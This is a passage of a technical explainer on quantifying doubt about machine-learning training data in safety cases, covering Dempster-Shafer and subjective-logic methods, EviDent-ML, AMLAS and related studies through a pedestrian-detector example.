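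The 2013 study of academic experts also needed a measure of how certain each source was, because the theory requires one, and as its title indicates, it used entropy. A formula can calculate a figure for an automated source, but human experts supply their own. Over many projects, a company could compare the masses its experts assigned with the faults found later, but a single assessment of one dataset provides no past record for this comparison.

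### From a combination rule to EviDent-ML

The 2022 paper, published in a track for new ideas, focuses on combining beliefs. *Evidence-driven Data Requirements Engineering* (2022), which Dey presented at a doctoral symposium that August, outlines a wider, three-layered framework in which stakeholders first write verifiable data requirements and then judge the dataset against them. The framework uses Dempster-Shafer theory because a judgement may remain inconclusive for lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *A Multi-layered Collaborative Framework for Evidence-driven Data Requirements Engineering* (2023) adds a template for writing the requirements.

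The full version is *EviDent-ML* (2025), a doctoral thesis that Lee supervised at Ajou University in South Korea. It divides the work into seven steps in three layers. The steps in the table come from the thesis, and the last column illustrates what each might produce for the pedestrian detector.

| Layer | Step | Possible result for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1. Explore the operational domain | A list of conditions, including dusk and wet streets |
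| Problem | 2. Explore goals and requirements | "The car brakes for any pedestrian in its path, including wheelchair users" |
| Problem | 3. Explore risk factors | A list of dangerous misses, with a wheelchair user at dusk near the top |
| Data | 4. Elicit and analyse data requirements from the goals | A diagram linking the braking goal to what the frames must show |
| Data | 5. Specify the data requirements | "At least 2,000 frames of wheelchair users in low light", with the evidence that would verify it |
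| Evidence | 6. Consolidate the evidence | Counts of frames by light and type of pedestrian, and results of label checks |
| Evidence | 7. Combine beliefs and prepare a quality assurance case | Each expert's masses, the combined masses, and an argument about the dataset's quality |

The developer specifies the requirements, collects the data, and then consolidates the evidence from exploratory data analysis, which means counting, plotting and inspecting the data before training. The experts then state how convincing they find this evidence, and the developer passes the combined masses up the assurance case, from the individual requirements to the claim about the whole dataset. A prototype tool supplies the templates and does the arithmetic.

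The problem and data layers respond to the gap that Heyn and colleagues heard about from practitioners, who had no criteria for how much variety their data needed. They also change what the experts disagree about. A and B gave opposite verdicts partly because each was thinking of a different property of the dataset. If the developer asks them about separate requirements, much of the conflict may disappear:

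- On whether at least 95% of the pedestrians in daylight frames have a label, A assigns 0.8 to "met", 0.05 to "not met" and 0.15 to "not known". B has not checked the labels and puts everything on "not known".
- On whether the dataset has at least 2,000 low-light frames of wheelchair users, B assigns 0.05 to "met", 0.9 to "not met" and 0.05 to "not known". A has not looked and puts everything on "not known".

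Under either rule, combining an opinion with a complete "not known" leaves the opinion unchanged, so the conflict on both requirements is 0. If the dataset is fit only when it meets both requirements, and the two judgements are independent, the belief in "fit" is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The belief in "unfit" is the chance that at least one requirement fails, 1 − 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.91. With the single broad question, Dempster's rule favoured "fit" at 0.57 and Yager's rule put nearly half the mass on "not known". The developer could not have learned from either result that the dataset needed footage of wheelchair users.

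In this example, the wording of the question mattered more than the combination rule. Some requirements need no belief masses because they can be checked by counting, such as whether 2,000 frames are labelled as showing mobility aids. Experts still have to judge whether 2,000 frames are enough, whether the labels are reliable, and whether the list of requirements is complete. There may still be real conflict on these questions, and Yager's rule has the advantage of not hiding it.

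Like a coverage score, the combined belief does not account for conditions that nobody thought of. Consulting several kinds of expert makes such omissions less likely, which is a reason to involve the road-safety engineer before data collection starts, not only at the final review.

### CityPersons and the study with 36 participants

The 2023 paper includes a preliminary case study on CityPersons, a public benchmark that adds pedestrian labels to the Cityscapes street images. According to the abstract, the case study shows that the framework is useful for understanding data requirements and assessing confidence in the dataset. CityPersons is a sensible test because its limits are well known: the makers of Cityscapes filmed by day and avoided heavy rain and snow. A panel whose operational domain included dusk should therefore soon find an unmet requirement. Because the method's own designers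 ran the case study, it can show that the steps are workable, but not that other people would find the same gaps.

The thesis includes a case study on whether the method eases collaboration, makes requirements easier to trace, and uncovers blind spots and missing requirements. It also reports a feasibility study and a replication, with 36 participants in total from industry and academia. Some groups used the new method and others a "traditional approach". The work covered two domains, pedestrian detection for autonomous cars and electricity demand forecasting for smart grids. The thesis concludes that the new method was more effective for eliciting data requirements and evaluating experts' confidence in the data, and that it produced traceable artefacts more systematically.

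The abstract gives no effect sizes, and the design limits what the result can support. Because the participants worked in groups, the study had fewer than 36 independent observations. If the traditional groups had no templates, any advantage of the new method may come from using a structured checklist rather than from belief masses. The finding about requirements is easier to interpret than the other, because researchers can count requirements and judge whether they are verifiable.

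"More effective" is harder to define for evaluating confidence. A good assessment should give low belief to datasets that lead to unsafe detectors and high belief to those that don't. The abstract reports no comparison between the groups' combined beliefs and the errors of models trained on the data. The results therefore support using EviDent-ML to organise discussions about data and record their outcome. They don't establish that a safety assessor can use a combined belief of 0.57 or 0.32 to judge whether a dataset will lead to an unsafe detector.

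A method that helped in both domains is less likely to depend on some peculiarity of street scenes, because load forecasting uses tables of past demand instead of images and has different hazards.

### Data requirements without a panel of experts

EviDent-ML assumes that a developer can gather several experts. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (DRGM), a 2025 preprint by Yamani, Alamoudi and colleagues, presents a method for teams that cannot. The method guides non-experts to the data requirements of a machine-learning system using a goal model, a diagram that breaks a broad goal, such as "the data are of good quality", into smaller goals and tasks. Yamani and colleagues built the model by surveying the scientific literature, so a new team starts from problems that other projects have already reported. According to the preprint, the resulting requirements matched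 those of real projects.

Both methods derive requirements from goals, which is step 4 of EviDent-ML, but they draw on different knowledge. A model built from the literature should include checks that any team needs, such as those for label errors, missing values and imbalance. It is less likely to include a requirement to cover wheelchair users at dusk, because that comes from the purpose of one product and the streets where it will operate. A small developer could start from the general model and then spend a few hours with a road-safety engineer, asking only about the dangers of this particular use.

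## How can measurements of a dataset be turned into a stated degree of doubt?

EviDent-ML asks experts how convincing they find the evidence, so its belief masses depend on personal judgement. If the evidence consists of checks that pass or fail, a developer can calculate the masses from the counts instead. The usual tool is subjective logic, which combines probabilistic logic with ideas from Dempster-Shafer theory. Jøsang's draft book *Subjective Logic* (2013) describes its purpose as expressing uncertainty about probability values themselves. For example, an estimate that 90% of the labels are correct is less certain after checking ten labels than after checking ten thousand.

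### Building an opinion from counts

In subjective logic, an opinion about a claim has four numbers. Belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u are belief masses that sum to 1. The base rate a is the probability one would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5 for a yes/no claim. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

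W is the prior weight, which sets how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. It is usually 2 for a yes/no claim. Belief, uncertainty and the base rate can be combined into a single probability by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate and adding the belief, E = b + a·u.

Suppose the developer picks labels at random and has a second annotator check each one. A label passes if the two annotators agree.

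| Passed | Failed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The first and last rows have the same expected probability, although the developer knows nothing in the first case and a good deal in the last. According to *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), an opinion of exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0 would require an infinite amount of evenly split evidence.

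The base rate (a) matters most when evidence is scarce. Jøsang's 2016 tutorial *Subjective Logic* (not the book of the same title) gives an example with two observations for a claim, one against it and a base rate of 0.9. The expected probability is 0.76, compared with 0.6 for a base rate of 0.5. The prior weight (W) matters too, since with W = 20, eight passed checks would give a belief of only 0.29 and an uncertainty of 0.71. A developer should therefore report a and W along with the opinion.

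Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, which shows how plausible each possible pass rate is. This is useful because safety requirements usually set a minimum rate. If at least 95% of labels must be correct, the probability of meeting the requirement is about 37% after eight passes and 98% after eighty. An assessor who took the belief of 0.8 after eight passes as an 80% chance of meeting the requirement would be far too confident.

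Adding counts also avoids a problem with Dempster's rule, which turned two inspectors' findings of 90% correct labels into near-certainty. If each inspector finds 45 correct labels out of 50, each opinion is 0.87 belief, 0.10 disbelief and 0.04 uncertainty (rounded). Adding the counts gives 90 correct out of 100, and an opinion of 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02. The uncertainty falls by half, but the estimated share of correct labels stays near 90%.

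### Counting the same check ten times

The formulas assume that every count is new evidence. Suppose a script compares the same eight labels with the same second annotations on ten nights. The log contains eighty passes, which give a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The developer has still checked only eight labels, so the correct figures are 0.8 and 0.2.

Repeated evidence is harder to spot when the checks look different. A developer might report label agreement, coverage and a detector's recall as separate evidence, although all three come from the same frames. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that the assumption of independent evidence is often violated in practice, for instance when several metrics use one dataset.

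Subjective logic has several fusion operators for combining opinions, and the choice depends on whether the sources are independent. Cumulative fusion adds the counts, while averaging fusion averages them. For ten reports of the same eight checks, averaging gives the correct uncertainty of 0.2. If ten inspectors each checked eight different labels, averaging would still give 0.2, and the developer would get credit for only 8 of the 80 checks. Many cases fall in between, because inspectors' samples partly overlap or contain neighbouring frames from the same drive. As with a panel of experts, the simplest remedy is to count shared evidence once, which here means counting distinct frames and drives before forming any opinion.

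### A framework for the claim "the dataset is not biased"

Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic*, apply these formulas to a whole dataset. The researchers, from Huawei and Ulm University, propose four steps:

1. State the claim to assess, such as "the dataset is not biased".
2. Split it into smaller claims that evidence can support. They split this one into "the dataset is accurate" and "the dataset is representative", and both must hold.
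3. Find sources of evidence for each smaller claim and convert their results into evidence for and against it.
4. Calculate an opinion from each source, fuse the opinions about the same claim, and combine the results for the smaller claims.

Evidence of a dataset's accuracy could come from repeated measurements, a comparison of several sensors, or agreement between annotators measured by Cohen's kappa. For representativeness, a developer could compare the dataset with population figures or calculate how evenly it covers the classes. Converting a result into evidence can require judgement. A yes/no vote is easy to count, but someone has to decide whether a rating of 3 out of 5 supports the claim.

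The fourth step joins two smaller claims, "accurate" and "representative", with a logical "and". If the claims are independent, their expected probabilities multiply, so 0.9 for "accurate" and 0.5 for "representative" give 0.45 for "not biased". Independence is doubtful here, because a team that never thought of wheelchair users may fail to film them and also fail to label the few who appear.

The framework offers three ways to set the uncertainty. The first uses a fixed prior weight, as above. The second varies this weight with how doubtful the evidence is. In the third, the developer fixes the uncertainty in advance and divides the rest between belief and disbelief in the ratio r to s. The table applies all three methods to made-up counts and shows belief, disbelief and uncertainty in that order.

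| Way of setting uncertainty | 8 passed, 2 failed | 80 passed, 20 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prior weight of 2 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 |
| Weight of 10, for doubtful evidence | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09 |
| Uncertainty fixed at 0.30 | 0.56, 0.14, 0.30 | 0.56, 0.14, 0.30 |

If the uncertainty is fixed, repeating the same checks can't create false certainty, but extra independent checks can't reduce the doubt either. The developer also needs a reason for choosing 0.30.

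### Measuring class balance

Ouattara and colleagues tested only one source of evidence, the balance between classes. Ideally, each of the K classes in a dataset would have a share of 1/K. They take r as the proportion of classes whose share is within a tolerance of 1/K, and s as the remaining proportion.

The paper illustrates balance with two datasets of 5,200 items in six classes. The imbalanced one has 100, 100, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 items per class, or 1.9% to 38.5% of the total. The balanced one has between 857 and 876 items per class, or 16.5% to 16.8%. The paper does not calculate opinions for these examples, but applying its definition of r shows the effect of the tolerance. The ideal share is 16.7%, and three classes in the imbalanced dataset have 19.2%. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, no class is close enough and r is 0. With a tolerance of 3 points, those three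 classes qualify and r rises to 0.5. The balanced dataset has an r of 1 with either tolerance.

For this measure, they fix the uncertainty before counting the evidence:

$$U=\frac{\log N_s-\log N}{10},$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. N is the size of the dataset and N_s is a theoretical estimate of how many examples a model of a given complexity needs. The formula does not depend on what the examples show. If a developer copied every image once, U would fall by 0.03 or 0.07, depending on whether the logarithm is to base 10 or natural. This repeats the error of counting the same check twice.

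### Traffic signs from one source and from a hundred

The main experiment used a German collection of more than 50,000 traffic sign images in 43 classes. Ouattara and colleagues trained one network on the original data and another on the same data plus synthetic images of the rarer signs, made by interpolating between existing images.

| | Original data | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, disbelief, uncertainty | 0.50, 0.11, 0.39 | 0.64, 0, 0.36 |
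| Overall accuracy | 95.17% | 95.10% |
| Accuracy on warning signs | 95.19% | 95.40% |
| Accuracy on other signs | 89.95% | 91.68% |

Belief in balance rose, and the gap in accuracy between the two groups of signs fell from 5.24 to 3.72 percentage points. (The paper prints 3.88, which does not match its own accuracies.) The overall accuracy of 95.17% is also puzzling, because if every sign belongs to one of the two groups, more than 99% of the test images would have to show warning signs. The paper may have averaged the rows in different ways. One pair of networks with a small difference between them is weak evidence that a higher belief leads to a fairer model.

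The tolerance was 2 percentage points around an ideal share of 2.3%, so a class could have anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3% of the images and still count as balanced. Ouattara and colleagues chose this value because the opinion hardly changed for tolerances between 1.85 and 2.35 points. That stability does not guarantee a good measure of balance, because at a tolerance of 2.35 points even a class with no images would count as balanced.

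In a second experiment, they divided the data among 100 imaginary car manufacturers and removed all warning signs from a growing number of the shares. As that number rose from 0 to 100, accuracy on warning signs fell from 82% to 0%, and accuracy on other signs fell from 92% to 76%. They compared two ways of measuring the damage.

The first applied the class-share measure to the pooled data. Belief fell slowly until about 60 manufacturers had lost their warning signs, then dropped sharply. The wide tolerance probably explains the delay, since a class that starts with 1% of the images stays above the lower limit until about two thirds of its images are gone. Uncertainty stayed near 0.4 throughout.

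The second gave each manufacturer a single pass or fail, depending on whether the entropy of its class shares exceeded a threshold. Manufacturers would not need to reveal their images or labels. Belief fell steadily as more manufacturers failed. With 60 failures out of 100 and a prior weight of 2, the formulas give a belief of 0.39 and a disbelief of 0.59. With only ten manufacturers, uncertainty rises to about 0.17.

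Entropy is a lenient test of whether a dataset is missing any classes. The rule that Ouattara and colleagues use gives a threshold of about 4.81 bits for 43 classes. If a manufacturer's dataset had 30 equally common kinds of sign and none of the other 13, its entropy would be 4.91 bits, and it would pass.

### Balanced classes and the real road

The experiments did not measure accuracy or annotator agreement, and they did not combine "accurate" with "representative". They therefore produced opinions about class balance but not about the claim "the dataset is not biased". Ouattara and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave the other kinds of bias for later.

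Class balance is also a poor measure of representativeness. If the pedestrian dataset has 500,000 frames labelled "pedestrian" and 500,000 labelled "no pedestrian", both classes have the ideal share, so r is 1 and disbelief is 0, whether or not any frame shows a wheelchair user. If a developer instead samples dusk traffic faithfully and finds a pedestrian in 5% of frames, neither class is near 50%, so r is 0 and the measure produces only disbelief and uncertainty.

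Ouattara and colleagues accept that imbalance may reflect the real world, and suggest comparing a dataset's class shares with real frequencies in future. This comparison would fix the second case, but in the first case the developer needs a class for wheelchair users.

Synthetic images can also make the calculated uncertainty misleadingly low. An image interpolated between two photographs of a rare sign improves the balance and increases N, which probably explains why uncertainty fell from 0.39 to 0.36, but the image adds no observation of a real road.

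### Opinions about individual labels

Balance is a property of a whole dataset. According to *PaTAS* (2025), researchers have also applied subjective logic to single items and to parts of an item, such as a tampered region of an image.

In *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, a follow-up from late 2025, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues formed an opinion about each label. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by about 50 people, and took the majority answer as the reference. If 46 of 50 annotators agree with it, the opinion is 0.885 belief, 0.077 disbelief and 0.038 uncertainty. The average uncertainty fell from 0.29 with five annotators per image to 0.17 with ten, 0.09 with twenty and 0.04 with fifty.

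These averages follow from the formula, since 2/(5 + 2) is 0.29 and 2/(50 + 2) is 0.04. The study also reports a perfect correlation between belief and agreement, but this too follows from the calculation, because belief is computed from agreement. The results illustrate how the opinions behave, but showing that the opinions identify wrong labels would require a separate source of truth.

The opinions could still help a developer decide which images need more annotators. An image with three votes for "pedestrian" and two against has an uncertainty of 0.29, and another twenty votes would be informative. An image with thirty votes for and twenty against has an uncertainty of only 0.04, and more votes would probably confirm that it is ambiguous.

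Like kappa, these opinions do not reveal mistakes that annotators share. If all fifty label a wheelchair user "no pedestrian", the belief in that label is 0.96. The study also suggests rating annotators by how often they agree with the reference label. Under that scheme, an annotator who alone labels wheelchair users correctly would look unreliable.

### Adding doubt about the data to a performance figure

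Safety assessors often see a test score but little information about the dataset behind it. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) uses subjective logic to lower confidence in a score when there are doubts about what the score depends on. Its example is a network that must recognise construction signs so that an automated car can hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test data, a recall of 98%.

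The counts give an opinion of 0.975, 0.021 and 0.004. The matching Beta distribution has a 95% interval from 0.956 to 0.991, so Herd and Burton suggest assuming a recall of 95.6%, the lower end of that interval.

They then reduce confidence in this figure by trust discounting, which combines an opinion about a score with a second opinion, with belief b′, about whether the score is trustworthy. Discounting multiplies the belief and disbelief in the first opinion by b′ and moves the rest to uncertainty. Their second opinion concerns calibration, which is how well the network's stated probabilities match how often it is right. After this step, the opinion has belief 0.971, disbelief 0.021 and uncertainty 0.01, and the cautious estimate of recall falls to 94%. Fraunhofer IKS's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, an account of the same work for a wider audience, gives about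 95%.

The paper gives an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the calibration opinion, but its formula yields 2/482, or about 0.004. Correcting this makes little difference to the result. More seriously, the discount may count the same errors twice. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause wrong classifications and so distort recall, but the 10 missed signs already include any such errors.

Discounting for dataset coverage is easier to justify, because a test gives little evidence about conditions missing from the data. Herd and Burton assumed a range of values for coverage of the traffic signs, which they did not measure. The lower end of the interval for recall fell to 0.91 with an assumed coverage of 99%, and to 0.70 with 90%.

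For the pedestrian detector, a dataset that lacks only wheelchair users at dusk covers 99 of the 100 pairs of conditions, which gives a belief in coverage of 0.97. If the detector finds 9,800 of 10,000 test pedestrians, discounting lowers the belief in its recall from 0.98 to 0.95 and raises uncertainty from almost 0 to 0.03. Because the discount spreads the effect of one specific gap over the whole score, an assessor might find that result acceptable even though the detector could miss every wheelchair user at dusk. Herd and Burton write that researchers still need to check empirically how well the adjusted figures capture the real statistical uncertainty.

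### A separate opinion for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) avoid some of this averaging by dividing the operational domain into situations, such as rain at night, and forming an opinion about each. They tested a detector on 10,000 street images from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. The table shows how many of the labelled people the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
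|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.65 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

The overall figure does not show that recall is low in fog at dawn or dusk, or that this low estimate is based on a small number of people. When Herd and colleagues weighted the separate opinions by how often each situation occurs, the expected recall was the same as for the pooled data, but the uncertainty was about 21 times higher. That uncertainty was still only 0.0017, so an assessor who read only the combined opinion would hardly notice the problem with fog.

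The separate opinions are more useful for deciding what to do. Low recall with low uncertainty means the model needs improvement, while adequate recall with high uncertainty calls for more tests. Herd and colleagues put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group, but its expected recall of 0.25 is too low to be called adequate. If the 22 people were independent cases, the Beta distribution would give only about a 0.5% chance that the true recall exceeds one half. They may not be independent, because several could come from the same photograph.

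The base rate also has more influence when evidence is scarce. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected recall in fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28, but barely changes the figure for clear days. The data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The resulting opinion was 0 belief, 0.33 disbelief and 0.67 uncertainty, with an expected recall of 0.33. That recall figure comes mostly from the base rate, so it should always be reported with its uncertainty.

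Dividing the domain more finely leaves fewer cases in each situation. Herd and colleagues also warn that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that their method cannot account for situations that nobody has listed. They defined situations by weather and time of day, so the method produces no separate opinion for wheelchair users.

The same approach can continue after a system goes into use. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, simulated a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. Confidence rises while the detector stays within its limit for missed cones and falls immediately when it exceeds the limit. The method assumes that successive periods of driving are independent, which is unlikely if the same fog affects all of them.

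In testing before the simulation, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The researchers added more uncertainty by hand, partly because they did not know enough about the dataset's quality. They could not calculate that amount from the counts, which describe only how the detector performed on the cones in the dataset.

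## How is doubt about training data argued in a safety case?

Counting items in a dataset, such as Herd and colleagues' traffic cones, cannot show whether the dataset resembles real road conditions. The developer has to argue in the safety case that it does, and a safety assessor has to judge the argument.

### Claims, strategies, evidence and context

Developers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols explained in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The diagram has a claim at the top, such as "the detector finds pedestrians throughout its operational domain". A strategy describes how the developer splits this claim into smaller ones, and the developer keeps splitting until a test result or other evidence directly supports each of the smallest claims. Context elements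 point to the documents that define what a claim means, such as the description of the operational domain. Assumptions are statements the developer relies on without proving them, and justifications give the reasons for a choice.

A claim in a safety case applies only within its stated context. If the operational domain description lists only adults on foot, children and cyclists, a claim about the detector can be true even if the car hits wheelchair users. An assessor therefore has reason to read the context before the evidence.

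### The data stage of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learning components, has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For each stage it provides a process and an argument pattern, a diagram with blanks for the developer to fill in. In the data stage, developers write the data requirements, generate and validate the data, then fill in the pattern.

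The data requirements should cover four properties:

- Relevance is how well the data match the system's sensors and the environment in which it will operate.
- Completeness is whether every condition of concern in the operational domain occurs in the data for every class.
- Accuracy concerns errors and variation in collecting, processing and labelling the data.
- Balance is whether each class has enough examples.

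Balance in AMLAS refers to classes and completeness to conditions. The missing wheelchair users at dusk are therefore a completeness problem.

Developers also write a justification report, which explains why data that meet the requirements would be good enough to train a safe model. They then produce three datasets: development data for training, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data, which the training team must not use. A generation log records how and why the developers collected, processed and augmented the data. During validation, they check the data against the requirements and consider how far the samples differ from the real environment.

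Paterson and colleagues want verification data, which don't have to be complete or balanced, to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. They recommend gathering the data with an "adversarial mindset", so the people who verify the pedestrian detector should film wheelchair users at dusk even if such scenes are rare in traffic.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the data stage with an invented detector of stop signs for British roads. In several places, its evidence does not quite match its requirements:

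- One requirement is an equal number of examples of every sign in the highway code. Some wildlife warning signs are too rare, so the developers merge them into one class. The new set of classes is balanced, but the data still don't meet the requirement for each sign.
- Another requirement is images of every viable combination of six features, including rain, fog and glare. The listed values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, before ruling out impossible ones. The only shortfall in the example concerns a single feature, heavy rain, and the developers fill it with synthetic images.
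- All signs in the images must be signs found on British roads. The images come from Germany, so the developers remove those with irrelevant signs. The remaining images still show roads where people drive on the right and most signs stand on that side.

These are simplified illustrations, not faults in a product, but they show why an assessor should compare the exact wording of each requirement with the evidence for it.

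### The data argument for the pedestrian detector

The table applies the AMLAS data pattern to the pedestrian detector. The claims about relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance together support the claim that the data meet the requirements.

| Claim | Evidence or context | What an assessor could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The data are sufficient to develop and verify the detector | The three datasets and the data requirements | Do frames from one drive appear in both the training and the verification data? |
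| Data that meet the requirements are good enough to train a safe detector | Justification report | Why 2,000 low-light frames of wheelchair users and not 200 or 20,000? Who looked for missing groups? |
| The data meet the requirements | Validation results and generation log | Do noon frames that software has darkened count towards the 2,000? |
| The data are relevant | Comparison of cameras and streets with the intended use | The test cars drove mainly from nine to five in summer |
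| The data are complete | Counts for each combination of light, weather and pedestrian | Who chose the categories, and how many different people do the frames show? |
| The data are accurate | A second team's check of the labels | Both teams followed the same labelling instructions |
| The data are balanced | Number of frames in each class | There are only two classes |

The claim about the requirements deserves the most scrutiny, because if nobody wrote a requirement for wheelchair users, the data can still pass every check below that claim. Paterson and colleagues write that expert review and statistical analysis may be necessary to justify the requirements. To justify the figure of 2,000, the developer could train the detector on increasing numbers of such frames and plot how often it misses other wheelchair users at dusk. If the miss rate has stopped falling by 2,000, more frames of the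 same kind would not help much, although the rate may still be too high.

### A published safety case for pedestrian braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system very like the running example. SMIRK runs in an industry-grade simulator. The team of researchers and engineers from several Swedish organisations published the full safety case for its machine-learning component, with the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS calls for. They believe this is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators.

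One safety case was large even though it covered a deliberately minimal operational domain. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a short safety case for city streets in all weathers.

They also found that training on simulated images particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A real street has many bags, bins, statues and shadows that a detector might mistake for a person, but a simulated street contains only the objects somebody has modelled. A low false-alarm rate in the simulator is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on the road.

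The developer of the pedestrian detector would face the same problem if it simulated wheelchair users at dusk. It could generate enough frames to meet the completeness requirement, but it would then have to show that they resemble real frames closely enough to be relevant.

Borg and colleagues claim that their evidence is sufficient to support a safety case for the machine learning in SMIRK. The claim applies to a system in a simulator, so the safety case is useful mainly as an example of how to connect requirements, data and tests in a form that outsiders can inspect. They also report that measuring object detector performance is unintuitive enough that project teams need training in it. Assessors probably need it too.

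*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) presents concepts and tools for arguing about the quality of test data. It cites a work on Badgers, Python software that deliberately creates faults in data. Developers could use such faults to test the evidence behind a claim. For example, they could remove the labels from 100 pedestrians in a copy of the test set and count how many of the missing labels the label check finds. If it found only 60, an assessor would know that "no errors found" is weak evidence that the labels are complete.

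### Nine areas where training data need confidence

AMLAS covers four properties of data, and an assessor may question whether these are enough. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory derived a longer list from DO-178C, a key document on aircraft software safety. In conventional projects, engineers break high-level requirements down into low-level ones that programmers can turn directly into code, and reviewers check the low-level requirements for properties such as accuracy, consistency and traceability. Banks and Ashmore treat training data as an abstract form of low-level requirements and translate those checks into nine areas.

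| The data should | Possible question about the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | Do the labels mark everyone for whom the car should brake? |
| Not contain bias | Do the frames favour certain streets or hours? |
| Be sufficient | Which conditions have few frames or little variety? |
| Be correct in form and meaning | Does every box lie inside its frame, and does it enclose a person? |
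| Address normal and abnormal behaviour | Do the frames include a dirty or dazzled camera? |
| Be self-consistent | Do similar shapes have different labels? |
| Conform to standards | Which labelling standard did the annotators follow? |
| Be compatible with the computer that will run the model | Do the frames match the format that the car's computer processes? |
| Be verifiable | Can someone check each data requirement? |

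Banks and Ashmore illustrate six of the areas with a fictional drone that uses sensor readings to classify whether it is in the air, approaching, landing or landed. A very smooth landing on wet ground may produce readings like those in flight, because reflections mislead the laser altimeter and the accelerometers register little. The data then contain similar readings with different labels. Relabelling would not help, so the designers may have to add a sensor, as with the pedestrian detector's dim shapes at dusk.

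The example also suggests that a developer with landing data from only certain conditions can restrict the drone to those conditions until it has more data. The developer of the pedestrian detector could similarly switch the system off at dusk, but pedestrians would then lose its protection at that hour.

Each of the aviation checks corresponds to at least one of the nine areas. Banks and Ashmore infer that the areas are necessary, but this correspondence shows instead that the list covers all the old checks. Those checks were designed for ordinary software, so the list could still lack something specific to data. Banks and Ashmore call the nine areas a bare minimum and mention further concerns, such as where the data came from and whether investigators can audit it later.

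### Three places where doubt enters the argument

Even if every box in the diagram has evidence, the connections between boxes can be weak. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine these connections using a 2011 proposal by Hawkins and others to separate the safety argument, which gives the reasons the system is safe, from a confidence argument, which gives the reasons to believe the safety argument. The confidence argument covers three kinds of assertion.

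Asserted context means that the definitions and assumptions are appropriate for the claim. Burton (2023), in the talk *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, asks whether people agree on what counts as a pedestrian and where pedestrians might appear. If the annotators' instructions exclude seated people, the claim that the labels are accurate rests on the wrong definition.

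Asserted evidence, which Burton and Herd call asserted solution, means that the evidence is trustworthy and sufficient for the claim. The second team's finding that 5% of pedestrians had no label may be correct for daytime frames, but it does not support a claim about dusk if the team checked no dusk frames.

Asserted inference means that the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the larger one. The developer might have 2,000 correctly labelled low-light frames of wheelchair users that all show the same two volunteers. The data could then meet every written requirement and still be insufficient, because nobody required a variety of people.

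Burton and Herd apply the three assertions to safety requirements and to the detection of unfamiliar inputs. For data, they list the claims that the datasets are a suitable selection and that their labels and other metadata are accurate, but they do not analyse the assertions behind these claims. They note that synthetic images can reduce doubt about labels, because the software records where it drew each person, but that they increase doubt about whether the selection matches the real environment.

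Each confidence argument has to give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the remaining uncertainties, and explain why these are too small to cause concern. Burton and Herd judge how serious an uncertainty is using four levels taken from S. C. Dow. The table gives examples of these levels for the pedestrian data.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The world varies at random | The number of wheelchair users a car passes differs from day to day |
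| 2 | The probability itself, given the evidence | 3,000 scenes without a wheelchair user allow a frequency of up to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | All 3,000 scenes come from daytime in summer |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands the structure of the problem | The list of pedestrian types may omit a group |

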